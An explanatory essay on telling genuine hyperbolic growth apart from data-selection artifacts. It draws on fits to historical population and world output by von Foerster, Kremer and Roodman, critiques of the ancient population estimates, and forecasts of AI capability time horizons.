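# Telling real superexponential growth from selection artifacts in capability data

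## Exponential, superexponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. Because the rate never changes, every doubling takes the same time. A town whose population grows 2% a year, for example, doubles in size every 35 years. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Hyperbolic growth is a kind of superexponential growth in which the rate rises as a power of the level already reached. A hyperbolic curve goes to infinity at a finite date, called the singularity date.

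Researchers have fitted hyperbolic curves to world population and to gross world product (GWP), the world economy's total annual output. Since 2025, forecasters have also argued over whether AI capabilities follow a superexponential curve. Some of the acceleration in such data is real, and some comes from how people chose the events, records, time intervals or units. The two can be hard to tell apart on a graph.

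### The growth equation

One equation covers both exponential and hyperbolic growth. Let y be the level of whatever is growing, dy/dt its gain per unit of time, and s a positive constant that sets the pace:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s·y^B. The scale exponent B therefore measures how strongly this rate increases with y. The rate doubles when y quadruples if B = 0.5, and it does not depend on y if B = 0.

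For B = 0 the solution is the ordinary exponential, where y₀ is the starting level and e is about 2.718:

y = y₀·e^(s·t)

The level stays finite at every date, however distant, and the doubling time is always 0.693/s.

For B above 0 the solution has a different form. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a study of GWP over 12,000 years, writes it this way:

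y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

The bracket starts out positive and shrinks at a steady pace as time passes. Because the power outside it is negative, y grows without limit as the bracket nears zero. The bracket reaches zero at

t_c = y₀^(−B) / (s·B)

and t_c is the singularity date. A little rearranging shows that the growth rate at any moment equals 1 / (B × time left until t_c). So if B is 0.5 and the quantity is now growing at 4% a year, the singularity is 50 years away, whatever the present level. Each doubling also takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, namely 2^(−B). At B = 1 every doubling takes half as long as the last. At 0.55, Roodman's estimate for GWP, it takes about a third less.

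B = 1 gives the textbook hyperbola, and some of the debate about economic history has been about whether the data fit that value. In a comment on the essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Roodman argued that what matters is whether B is above zero. He is right about the mathematics, since B = 0.2 also produces a singularity, though the doubling times shorten more gradually than they do with B = 1.

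A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date because its equation is continuous, so growth feeds back on itself at every instant. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) shows this with a growth model that diverges at a finite date in continuous time but not in discrete steps, because a finite number of finite additions has a finite sum. A fitted singularity date is best read as a date by which the equation must have stopped describing the world.

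### What the curves look like on a graph

Exponential and hyperbolic curves are hard to tell apart on ordinary axes because both look flat for a long time and then nearly vertical. The usual solution is a logarithmic vertical axis, on which 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced. On that graph, exponential growth is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, while hyperbolic growth bends upward and goes vertical at the singularity date.

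A hyperbola becomes a straight line if the horizontal axis is also logarithmic and shows the time remaining until the singularity date, so that 1,000, 100 and 10 years before it are equally spaced. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plainer companion to his technical paper, plots the same GWP series on all three kinds of graph, and on the last it runs close to a straight line. The slope of such a line is set by −1/B. An exponential on these axes rises and then levels off, because the nine years from ten years to one year before the date take up as much width as the 900 years from 1,000 to 100, and steady growth adds much less in nine years than in 900.

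To draw this second graph, an analyst must first pick a singularity date, and normally picks the one that makes the points line up best. A straight line on log-log axes is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it looks.

### Two series that start alike

Two made-up series, A and B, both start at 1. In series A, every doubling takes 7 months. In series B, the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the next four take 6.3, 5.67, 5.1 and 4.6 months. Five doublings take 35 months in A and 28.7 in B.

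*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the appendix on dates to the scenario *AI 2027*, used the 10% rule to represent superexponential progress in AI. The doubling times in B form a geometric series. Its infinite sum is the first term divided by the fraction by which each term shrinks, so infinitely many doublings take 7 / 0.1 = 70 months, or just under six years.

| Months from start | Series A | Series B |
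|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 28 | 16 | 29 |
| 42 | 64 | 415 |
| 56 | 256 | about 39,700 |
| 70 | 1,024 | infinite |

After 14 months the two series differ by 8%, which is less than the measurement error in most data on AI or ancient economies. By month 28 they differ by a factor of 1.8, and an observer with good data would notice that A is too slow. But the observer could then fit a faster exponential. One that doubles every 5.7 months passes through both ends of series B's first five doublings and stays within about 26% of it in between, so two and a half years of noisy data could easily fail to rule it out.

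A smooth curve through series B is a hyperbola with a scale exponent of about 0.15. The physicist and blogger titotal points out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the starting level does not appear in the sum of the doubling times. Series B would still reach infinity in month 70 if it started at a billionth instead of 1. The 10% rule therefore fixes the singularity date regardless of how capable systems are today.

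Titotal also objected to describing the model as "superexponential", since the word names no particular curve. Shrinking doubling times do not guarantee a singularity. Suppose successive doublings take 7 months, 7/2 months, 7/3 months, 7/4 months and so on. They shorten much faster at first than in series B, and the first five take only 16 months in total. But the sum of the doubling times grows without limit, so the curve does not reach infinity at any finite date. Double exponentials, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, also have shrinking doubling times but no singularity. Roodman notes that one of the standard models of long-run population and technology has solutions of this kind. So evidence that growth is speeding up does not by itself show that it is hyperbolic.

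### Three things people call acceleration

When a growth rate rises smoothly, as in series B, the curve has no take-off point. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) stresses that a hyperbola's growth rate rises throughout, so any date chosen as the start of its fast phase is arbitrary.

A growth rate can also step up once and then hold steady. The date of the step is called a breakpoint, and on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis it appears as a corner between two straight lines. A quantity that doubled every 7 months until some date and every 3.5 months afterwards has accelerated, but its growth is exponential on both sides of the breakpoint, so neither trend implies a singularity. A single hyperbola fitted to all the data will still imply a singularity date, because it bends upward to follow the change in slope.

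Finally, several fast years may have fallen together by chance, with no change in the underlying growth rate. Suppose a series has a steady long-run growth rate, and each year is independently as likely to land above it as below it. The last three years will all be fast one time in eight. Someone who follows ten unrelated series like this has about a three-in-four chance of seeing at least one end with three fast years, and people will write about that one.

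Analysts have read recent AI data in all of these ways. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post from early 2026, reports that one measure of AI ability has jumped to doubling roughly every 3.5 months and predicts that the pace will slow again within a year or two. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures. On three of them, the best predictor was two straight trends separated by a one-time jump, with progress two to three times as fast after the jump, though several smoothly bending curves did nearly as well.

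Some statistical terms are needed for sorting such cases out:

- A residual is the gap between a data point and the fitted curve. Residuals that are all positive at one end and all negative in the middle suggest the curve has the wrong shape.
- A standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary if chance had dealt a different sample. Roodman's 0.55 for B has a standard error of 0.05, which puts zero eleven standard errors away, if the model and the ancient figures are sound.
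- A p-value is the probability of a pattern at least as strong as the one observed if the null model, the plain account that a claim of acceleration has to beat, were true. For the three fast years above it is one in eight, or 0.125.
- A selection rule is the stated or unstated rule by which events, models or tasks got into the dataset.

None of the first three offers much protection against a bad selection rule. A p-value is calculated from the dataset as given, and a dataset can bend upward for reasons unrelated to growth. People who list historical milestones usually remember more of the recent ones, so the gaps between milestones shrink toward the present. Averaging over unequal intervals hides early bursts of growth. The first two points in Roodman's GWP series are 5,000 years apart, while the last two are nine years apart. A dataset that keeps only record-breaking AI models can appear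 to speed up when companies merely release models more often, a problem Epoch AI built one version of its data to avoid. Joining data from a slow era to data from a fast one creates a bend where they meet. The units may also be at fault, because, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues, a benchmark score may show that one model is better than another without showing by how much. Stretching the top of such a scale makes progress appear to accelerate. All of these are selection artifacts in the broad sense of patterns created by how the data were handled.

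### What the shape does to an AI forecast

METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, or doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, ten more doublings would take three years and turn a horizon of one working day into about four working years. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite at the end of the same three years.

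The shape of the growth curve also determines which disagreements matter. Lifland and Jurkovic were forecasting when an AI could do all of a top company's coding, and they disagreed widely about the horizon it would need at 80% reliability (a stricter standard than METR's usual one). Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half of work, and Lifland's was ten years. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. If the doubling time stays constant, and the other parts of their model are left out, that disagreement shifts the date by about 28 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it shifts the date by less than eight. On a hyperbola, the horizon grows so quickly near the end that the required horizon has little effect on the date. The rate at which doubling times shrink matters much more. Cutting it from 10% to 5% moves the singularity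 from 45 months away to 90.

In April 2025 Lifland gave exponential and superexponential growth 45% each, and Jurkovic gave them 50% and 40%. Both put the remaining 10% on doublings that get slower. These odds covered only growth built into the time horizon itself. Their model also included AI's help with AI research, which bends the curve upward too. When the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier forecast that December, the expected date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later. Most of the shift came from modeling the feedback from AI to AI research more carefully, and new data on AI progress had a smaller effect.

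## How hyperbolic curves were fitted to population and world output

Researchers have fitted hyperbolas to historical data in two ways. Some solve the growth equation for the level as a function of the date, then choose the constants that bring the curve closest to the data. Others leave the equation unsolved and check whether the growth between each pair of neighboring data points matches what the equation predicts from the level at the start. The first method treats a plague as a temporary deviation, after which the level returns to the original curve, while the second treats it as lowering the level from which later growth starts, which delays everything that follows.

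### A curve through two thousand years of population

Three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois produced the best-known solved curve. In textbook accounts of animal populations, growth slows as numbers rise and individuals compete for food, which works for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people are different because they communicate, so a larger population can form a stronger coalition against nature. They let the growth rate rise as a power of population, which is the growth equation of the previous section, and wrote its solution as

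N = K / (t_c − t)^k

Here N is population, t is the date, t_c is the singularity date and K is a constant. The exponent k is 1/B.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) used 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed merely to copy others. They fitted the curve by least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors. The fit put the singularity date at 2026.87 ± 5.5 years and the exponent k at 0.990 ± 0.009. B is therefore about 1.01, so each doubling takes about half the time remaining, and world population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left before the singularity. The typical error was 7%. The formula is a worse fit to the estimates that later authors preferred, giving about 95 million people for the year 1 where they have 170 million.

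The 0.87 of a year corresponds to 13 November, which is a Friday in 2026. The margin was 5.5 years either way, so the exact day meant nothing, and Roodman takes it as tongue in cheek. He also wonders how the estimation was done in the age of the slide rule. He guesses that the engineers first chose a date somewhat informally, then found the other two constants by ordinary least squares on logarithms. If so, the fit is good partly because the date was chosen to make it good.

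Von Foerster and colleagues tried a version of the end-date test. They wrote that, with the population evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They did not print the calculations. For Charlemagne and Elizabeth, the error is about a quarter of the time then left before the predicted date. They also ran the curve backward, which gives 200,000 people a million years ago. That is not absurd, but the curve does not reach a population of one until 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe.

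Andrey Korotayev's group in Moscow applied the same method to output. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development* gives their fit to Angus Maddison's GWP estimates for the years 1 to 1973:

GWP = 17,355,487 / (2005.56 − t)²

in billions of 1990 dollars. The square comes from theory. If population rises as one over the time left, and output per person above subsistence rises in proportion to population, their product rises as one over the time left squared. In the notation used here, B is 0.5. The singularity falls on 23 July 2005.

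The fit has an R² of 0.9986, meaning that the curve accounts for 99.86% of the variation in the data. But GWP grew so much in the 20th century that nearly all the variation lies there, so a curve can miss the early centuries badly with almost no effect on R². For the year 1, the formula gives $4.3 billion, while Roodman's series, which also relies mainly on Maddison's data, has $78 billion.

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted related curves to population and GWP in 2001, using economist Bradford De Long's long GWP series, and put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. They took a singularity in a model as a sign that a change of regime lies ahead, not that anything would become infinite.

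### More people, more ideas, more people

None of these fits explains why growth should depend on size. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gave an economic reason that needs only a few assumptions.

Output depends on technology, people and land. Because the amount of land is fixed, more people using the same technology produce less per head. Following Malthus, Kremer assumed that population rises when income per head is above subsistence and falls when it is below, so it settles at the number of people the current technology can feed. He also assumed that everyone has the same chance of inventing something useful. An idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it, so a population ten times as large improves its technology at ten times the percentage rate.

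In symbols, let A be the level of technology, p population, g the inventiveness of one person, and α the exponent on labor in the production function, roughly two-thirds. Then

- technology grows at the rate g·p;
- the population that technology can support is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)).

With α at two-thirds the power is 3, so doubling technology supports eight times as many people. It also follows that population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, which gives

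growth rate of population = [g / (1−α)]·p

This is the growth equation with B equal to 1. More people produce more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output feeds more people.

B does not have to be 1. Kremer also worked through a version, due to the economist Charles Jones, in which existing technology helps inventors less. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, B drops to two-thirds, and the curve is still a hyperbola.

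Kremer did not think the feedback between population and technology would continue forever. Populations cannot grow arbitrarily fast, so once technology improves faster than births can keep up with, income per head rises, and at high incomes people have fewer children. Without this fall in fertility, his equation would give an infinite population at a finite date. His full model includes the fall, so he offered the hyperbola only as a description of most of history.

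Korotayev's *A Compact Macromodel of World System Evolution* (2005) reduces the feedback between population and technology to two equations. Population grows toward the number that technology can support, and technology grows in proportion to population. Together the equations account for 99.78% of the variation in world population between 1650 and 1962, and for 96.2% when the period starts around 25,000 BCE. But Korotayev had to estimate the constant relating population to technological growth separately for each period. It is 0.041 for 500 BCE to 1962 and 0.32 for 10,000 to 500 BCE, nearly eight times as large. He takes this as evidence that the world system changed in the first millennium BCE, when ironworking spread across Eurasia within a few centuries. A less dramatic explanation is that B is below 1. His equations assume that B is 1, so the growth rate must fall in proportion to population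 going back in time. If it actually fell more slowly, the constant would have to be larger in the early period to compensate.

### Regressing growth on the level

To test the loop, Kremer put together a population series from one million BCE to 1990. He used the ecologist Edward Deevey's estimates before 10,000 BCE, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's up to 1900, and mostly United Nations figures after that. The early numbers are largely guesswork. He then calculated the average annual growth rate between each date and the next, and regressed these 37 rates on the population at the start of each interval.

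If technology improves at a rate that doesn't depend on population, the slope of that regression should be zero. Kremer found a slope of 0.524 with a standard error of 0.026, or about half a percentage point more annual growth for each extra billion people. The line passed close to the origin, as the theory requires.

Kremer estimated B by letting the regression choose the power of population that fitted best. His best-known estimate is 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112. It uses data up to 1960, before the fall in fertility, and gives more weight to growth rates measured over longer intervals, because chance variation averages out over time. Extending the data to 1980, which adds two observations, lowers the estimate to 1.03. Without the weights, the same extension raises it from 0.91 to 1.43. Kremer recommended taking the estimates "with a grain of salt", though all four are at least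 nine standard errors above zero.

A regression like this cannot show that population caused the acceleration, because anything else that sped up in a similar way would fit about as well. Kremer tested the calendar year as an alternative and found that it explained almost nothing. But he admitted that an exponential function of the year, with the right constant, could displace population, so he looked for other evidence.

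When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. The people of Flinders Island, the smallest region, had died out. If size had no effect, the four inhabited regions would fall in this order one time in 24. Population density followed a similar order, with 4.85 people per square kilometer in the Old World, 0.36 in the Americas and 0.026 in Australia, though the range of estimates for Tasmania straddles Australia's figure. Five regions are a small sample, but comparing them gives evidence about the cause of growth that a curve fitted to world totals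 cannot provide.

### The trouble with the error term

Kremer knew that the length of his intervals mattered. When he kept only evenly spaced data, nearly all of it at 200-year intervals, the slope doubled to 1.11 because the growth rate itself rises over 200 years. He noted in passing that random shocks would complicate things further. Roodman's paper, dated June 2020 and posted to arXiv in May 2026, starts from that complication.

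Kremer's regression models growth over an interval as a function of the starting level plus a random error with the same properties in every interval. If this holds for five-year intervals, it cannot also hold for ten-year intervals, because a shock in the first five years changes the level, which affects growth over the next five.

In a made-up example, a population starts at 100, and its percentage growth rate over each period is half its level. With no shocks it grows 50% to 150, then 75% to 262.5. A positive shock of 40 percentage points in the first period only takes it to 190 and then 370.5, which is 108 more than without the shock. A negative shock of the same size takes it to 110 and then 170.5, which is 92 less. The gain exceeds the loss because a larger population also grows faster. Over many periods this asymmetry increases until a few lucky paths grow explosively. Kremer's method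 assumes the same symmetric error for intervals of ten years and ten thousand, so it is inconsistent, and it is also likely to understate how often extreme histories occur.

The inconsistency in Kremer's method seems to reduce precision more than it biases the estimates. Roodman tested both methods on artificial histories generated with B set to 0.552. Kremer's overestimated B by only 0.019 on average, but its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136, against 0.05 for Roodman's. The artificial histories came from Roodman's own model, so his method was bound to do better.

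### Growth with chance built in

Roodman's remedy was a diffusion. A diffusion is a path that moves in tiny steps, each of which adds a predictable push and a random jolt, like a speck of dust that drifts on a current while air molecules knock it about. His equation for GWP, written Y, is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The first part is the earlier growth equation plus a constant rate δ at which productive capacity wears out or appreciates. In the second part, dW is the random jolt in the instant dt, and σ sets the size of the jolts. Because the steps are infinitely short, the same rule applies over any length of time, so the model no longer depends on a choice between five-year and ten-year steps.

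The arithmetic is easier with the quantity X = Y^(−B), the bracketed term in the previous section's solution for the hyperbola. GWP becomes infinite when X reaches zero. When randomness is added to the model, X fluctuates as it falls, and some paths reach zero early. In 1951, the mathematician William Feller studied whether and when such a process reaches zero.

Feller's formulas give the probability distribution of GWP after any length of time, given its starting level. Roodman could therefore calculate how probable each data point was given the one before it, whether the gap was nine years or 5,000. He then used maximum likelihood to choose the constants that made the whole observed series most probable. The formulas work only if B also controls how the jolts grow with GWP, and Roodman concedes that this restriction may misstate how random history was.

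He calculated world output by multiplying population by income per head, starting from 4 million people living on $400 a year in 10,000 BCE. He filled the gaps between Maddison's few early income figures by assuming that income moved with population. He gave the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones. He also fitted the model to a longer series starting in one million BCE, and ran each series with both yearly and ten-yearly data after 1950.

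| Data start | Data after 1950 | B (standard error) | Median singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | yearly | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 |
| 1 million BCE | every ten years | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 |
| 10,000 BCE | yearly | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 |
| 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 |

Roodman mildly prefers the fit in the last row. He doubts that one equation can cover the time before and after language evolved, some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. He also suspects that booms and recoveries in the yearly figures, in which a high year tends to precede a slow one, lower B. These reasons are sound, but the choice between yearly and ten-yearly data moves the median date by 19 to 26 years, more than the eight-year standard error on the 2047 figure would suggest.

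The results are much less sensitive to errors in the ancient data than to where the series ends. Dividing the oldest GWP figures by 2.7, and later ones by progressively less, gives a B of 0.49 and a median date of 2050. Multiplying them instead gives 0.62 and 2043. When Roodman stopped the data in 2000, the median date was 2031, and adding the next 19 years of data moved it to 2047.

### What a chance of 10^−69 means

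In Roodman's preferred fit, starting from GWP in 2019, the chance that GWP never becomes infinite is about 8 × 10^−70. He had hoped that adding randomness would make the singularity possible without making it certain, but it remained virtually certain.

In the model, the chance that growth does not explode is only 10^−69, because almost nothing in the equation could stop growth. A history that does not explode has to decay toward zero, and wear and tear outweighs growth only when GWP is below about $69 million a year. GWP was $73.6 trillion in 2019, so bad luck would have to shrink the world economy about a million-fold. The 10^−69 excludes the chance that the equation stops applying, for example because people have fewer children or run short of energy. Those are the reasons people would give for doubting the singularity.

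When started from 10,000 BCE, the same fit puts the median singularity at 1527 CE, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years. Some simulated histories take off before 3000 BCE, while others still have not by 5000 CE. The fit to the million-year series with yearly modern data implies that humanity, from the series' starting point, had a 98% chance of never taking off. Roodman suggests that either takeoff was unlikely and we are here to notice it only because it happened, or the model is substantially incomplete, "which surely it is".

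### Where history departs from the fit

Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the histories simulated from the fitted model. But the model was fitted to those same data, so Roodman ran a harder test. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier observations, simulated many paths forward, and recorded the percentile at which actual GWP fell among them. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, with no pattern over time.

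Observed gross world product (GWP) tends to stay above or below the predictions of Roodman's model for several data points in a row. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the model predicted from data through 1700. The 1870 and 1913 values were also above the 90th percentile, even though by then the fit included the start of the industrial revolution. Since 1960, observations have been low relative to the predictions. A formal test for such runs rejects the model (p = 0.007). A test of whether the percentiles are evenly spread, ignoring their order, does not reject it, though Roodman notes that the test has little power with 35 data points.

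The fitted curve overstates recent growth by nearly a factor of two. In a hyperbola, the growth rate equals 1 / (B × time left until the singularity), so with B at 0.55 and the singularity 28 years off, GWP should have been growing about 6.5% a year in 2019. It actually grew 3.5% a year between 2010 and 2019. The curve runs close to the level of GWP in every era, but the date of the singularity depends on the growth rate.

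Roodman also fitted the model to population since 10,000 BCE, which gave a B of 0.56 and a median singularity date of 2175. That B is about half of Kremer's 1.03. Roodman found little bias in Kremer's method, so much of the gap probably comes from the data, since Roodman's data run to 2019 and include decades of slowing population growth. The model fits income per head less well. Income per head barely changed for millennia and then rose sharply, which pushes the estimate of B up to 1.7.

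### Why steady growth is the hard case

Roodman argues that economists' models produce steady growth because economists built it into them, so these models are not grounds for dismissing the hyperbolic fits as curve-fitting.

In the standard model, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, an economy makes output from labor, capital and technology, and reinvests some of the output in capital. Labor and technology grow at fixed rates that the model does not explain. Economists call such inputs exogenous, and call an input endogenous when output feeds back into it. Capital cannot grow faster than labor and technology combined for long, because each additional machine per worker adds less output than the last. The economy therefore settles at a constant growth rate set by the growth of labor and technology.

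Roodman gives an example in which every input is endogenous, so reinvested output increases all of them. The economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment raises each input to 2. Doubling labor, capital and skills is like adding a second copy of the economy, so it doubles output. Doubling technology doubles output again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much output to reinvest, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold, to 36. In the generation after that, output rises 49-fold.

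In the example, output is x² when every input is at level x, and each input grows by x² per generation. In continuous time, the growth rate of output is then proportional to its square root, so B is 0.5. This is the value in Korotayev's formula and is within about one standard error of Roodman's 0.55. A B of 0.5 corresponds to constant returns to research, where a unit of output spent on research produces as much new technology as it always did. Roodman takes his estimate to mean that ideas have shown no clear tendency to get harder to find over the long run of history.

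Growth can explode even with weaker returns. In one version of his model, where a tenth of production depends on fixed natural resources, the economy stays unstable unless returns to research fall off about three times as steeply as he infers from recent American data. Constant positive growth requires the parameters to balance exactly, and if they are even slightly off, growth speeds up or dies away. Two of his simulated economies differ by a third of one percent in their starting stocks of technology, capital and skills, yet one explodes around 1800 and the other shrinks toward zero.

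The best evidence on the other side is that steady growth has happened. American income per head has grown about 1.7% a year since 1820. Jones's explanation is that ideas come from people, so steady population growth yields steady growth in income. Roodman objects that American population growth has fallen fourfold since the 1820s. I do not find this decisive, because

 a country draws on ideas from everywhere. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich without having invented most of what it uses. The population that matters is the world's, and its growth rate peaked only in 1968.

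The theoretical argument therefore depends on whether every input responds to output. For most of history population did, since more food meant more people. It stopped doing so when richer families began having fewer children, which broke the loop in Kremer's model. Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible way for growth to accelerate again, because machines that could plan and act as well as people would open up major new production possibilities.

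Even when every input is endogenous, a model economy can collapse instead of reaching infinite output. When Roodman added natural resources that renew slowly and that production depletes, the simulated economy took off about a thousand years sooner. The takeoff then exhausted the resources, and output fell to zero.

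## Whether the historical record shows steady acceleration or a few jumps

Kremer and Roodman each assumed that one equation describes growth over thousands of years. In 2020, Ben Garfinkel reviewed the ancient data behind such fits and challenged that assumption in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* He tested the claim that the growth rate of the world economy tended to rise in proportion to its size from the start of farming until the 20th century. His alternative was that growth stayed slow for thousands of years, with no upward trend in its rate, and then became much faster during a transition in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution.

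Both accounts predict that growth is faster now than in 1500, so they differ only on what happened earlier, when the data are worst. If the growth rate rises with size, growth should already have been speeding up between 10,000 BCE and 1500, while world population rose about a hundredfold.

### Fitting only the early data

Garfinkel imagines a population that does not grow before 1700 and grows 2% a year afterward. Its growth rate jumps once and does not depend on its size, yet fitting the growth equation to its whole history gives a scale exponent B significantly above zero. Kremer's estimate of B (1.22) and Roodman's (0.55) both come from data that run past 1900, so a small standard error on either estimate does not rule out a single jump. Roodman replied that the pattern of a fit's errors can still show that the model is wrong.

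Garfinkel fitted the equation to population estimates starting in 10,000 BCE and added the later data points one at a time. B was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750, although it was significantly below 1. With data through 1700, its confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5.

Kremer's approach of giving more weight to growth rates measured over longer intervals puts B above zero for most of the period. But this is mostly due to one observation, the growth between 10,000 and 5,000 BCE, and without it B is again indistinguishable from zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution. A result that depends so heavily on one guess about the Stone Age is weak evidence for either side, and Garfinkel says his regressions hardly affected his views.

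### Where the ancient figures come from

Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Kremer used figures from McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers.

In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), the economic historian Timothy Guinnane worked out how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their numbers. Sometimes they started from the first official census and worked backward. Where they had no data, they often gave a country a neighbor's growth rate or estimated how many people its economy could have supported. In their atlas, Afghanistan has exactly half of Iran's population in every year before 1900. Burma has figures from 400 BCE, though the earliest evidence the atlas cites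 is a count of houses in 1783. Of the 82 countries with figures for both the year 1 and the year 1000, 35% have populations that exactly double between those dates.

McEvedy and Jones's world total for the year 1 matters most here. They put it 100 million below the figure for 1000, and defended the choice by saying it fitted the "exponentially rising curve that everyone agrees best describes mankind's population growth". Because they chose the year 1 figure to suit the curve, anyone who fits a curve to it is partly recovering what the pair already believed.

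This circularity weakens Garfinkel's regressions as well as Kremer's. Guinnane thinks McEvedy and Jones wanted their figures to show a constant growth rate until the late Middle Ages. If so, an estimate of B near zero for those centuries may reflect only that preference. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), a post on an ancient historian's blog, makes the same objection to using such figures as evidence of smooth exponential growth.

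Switching to another dataset helps less than one might expect. Angus Maddison, whose GWP estimates Roodman mainly used, took many of his early population figures from McEvedy and Jones's atlas. Guinnane found that Maddison had changed only 23% of them for the year 1000 and 40% for 1500. The atlas is also a source for HYDE, a widely used database of historical population and land use. McEvedy and Jones said that their world totals agree with earlier ones largely by construction. So close agreement among published series is weak evidence that they are right.

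Historians and archaeologists have since criticized the atlas harshly. Devereaux (2023), in *Collections*, a blog on ancient history, calls such works "mostly built on sand". He says modern estimates for ancient Greece range from 3 to 6 million people, while the atlas gives 2.5 million for 400 BCE and 2 million for the year 1. Even a real census can be interpreted in different ways. If Augustus counted only men, as the Roman Republic had, Italy had more than twice the population that most scholars accept. Devereaux thinks the lower figure is fairly secure, but he knows of almost nowhere else in the ancient world with evidence this good.

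In *Beyond kingdoms and empires*, the archaeologist David Wengrow reports that archaeologists now estimate that 10 to 15 million people lived in the Maya lowlands in 500 CE, while the atlas gives 2 million for all of Mexico. This revision alone adds at least 4% to a world total of about 200 million. Estimates for the Americas as a whole span a factor of 20, according to Book and Sword's *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (2025).

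### What an error in the year 1 does

In Kremer's series, world population is 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before the year 1 and every 1,130 years afterward, so growth sped up. The table changes only the middle figure.

| Population in the year 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BCE to 1 | Doubling time, 1 to 1500 |
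|---|---|---|
| 85 million (half) | 2,270 years | 650 years |
| 113 million (1.5 times lower) | 2,070 years | 790 years |
| 170 million (Kremer) | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| 255 million (1.5 times higher) | 1,670 years | 2,040 years |
| 340 million (double) | 1,560 years | 4,660 years |

If the population in the year 1 was half of Kremer's estimate, growth became 3.5 times as fast after that year. If it was double his estimate, growth slowed to a third of its earlier pace. Growth was equally fast before and after that year if the population was about 231 million, 36% above his estimate. Published estimates for the year 1 lie up to about 30% on either side of their average, so the highest is nearly twice the lowest.

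An error in the year-1 figure changes the later period's growth rate far more than the earlier one's, because the later period lasts 1,500 years and the earlier one 10,000. Doubling the figure raises the annual growth rate before year 1 by less than a fifth but cuts the rate after it by three-quarters.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who defended continuous acceleration in the comments on Garfinkel's essay, accepted this point after a similar calculation. If the world grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, and had always grown at that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the preceding 10,000 years, which nobody believes, so growth must have sped up. But if it only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about hundredfold growth, which is much easier to believe. Christiano concluded that the evidence for acceleration between the invention of farming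 and 1500 mostly disappears.

The evidence for acceleration after 1500 is much stronger. World population reached about 1.6 billion in 1900, having doubled about every 210 years since 1500. Even if the true population in 1500 was twice the estimate, growth from 1500 to 1900 was still about one and a half times as fast as in the previous 1,500 years.

### What radiocarbon dates add

Archaeologists can estimate ancient populations without relying on the atlas. More remains should mean more people, so they count how many remains, such as charcoal and bones, date from each period, and correct for the loss of older material over time.

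Garfinkel looked at published population curves of this kind for several regions. Most show a sharp rise in one stretch of time, often followed by a flat or falling population. Growth rates over the few thousand years containing these rises were comparable to the usual estimates for the years 1 to 1500. He took this as weak evidence against a steadily rising rate, but he worked from the graphs in the papers and did no statistical analysis.

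Christiano objected that the jumps come at different dates in different regions, and that no single technology or climate event lines up with them. He had simulated continuously accelerating growth with a lot of randomness, and individual runs looked much like the radiocarbon curves. An analyst who can join two unrelated curves wherever the data bend will get a good fit even if nothing special happened at that point.

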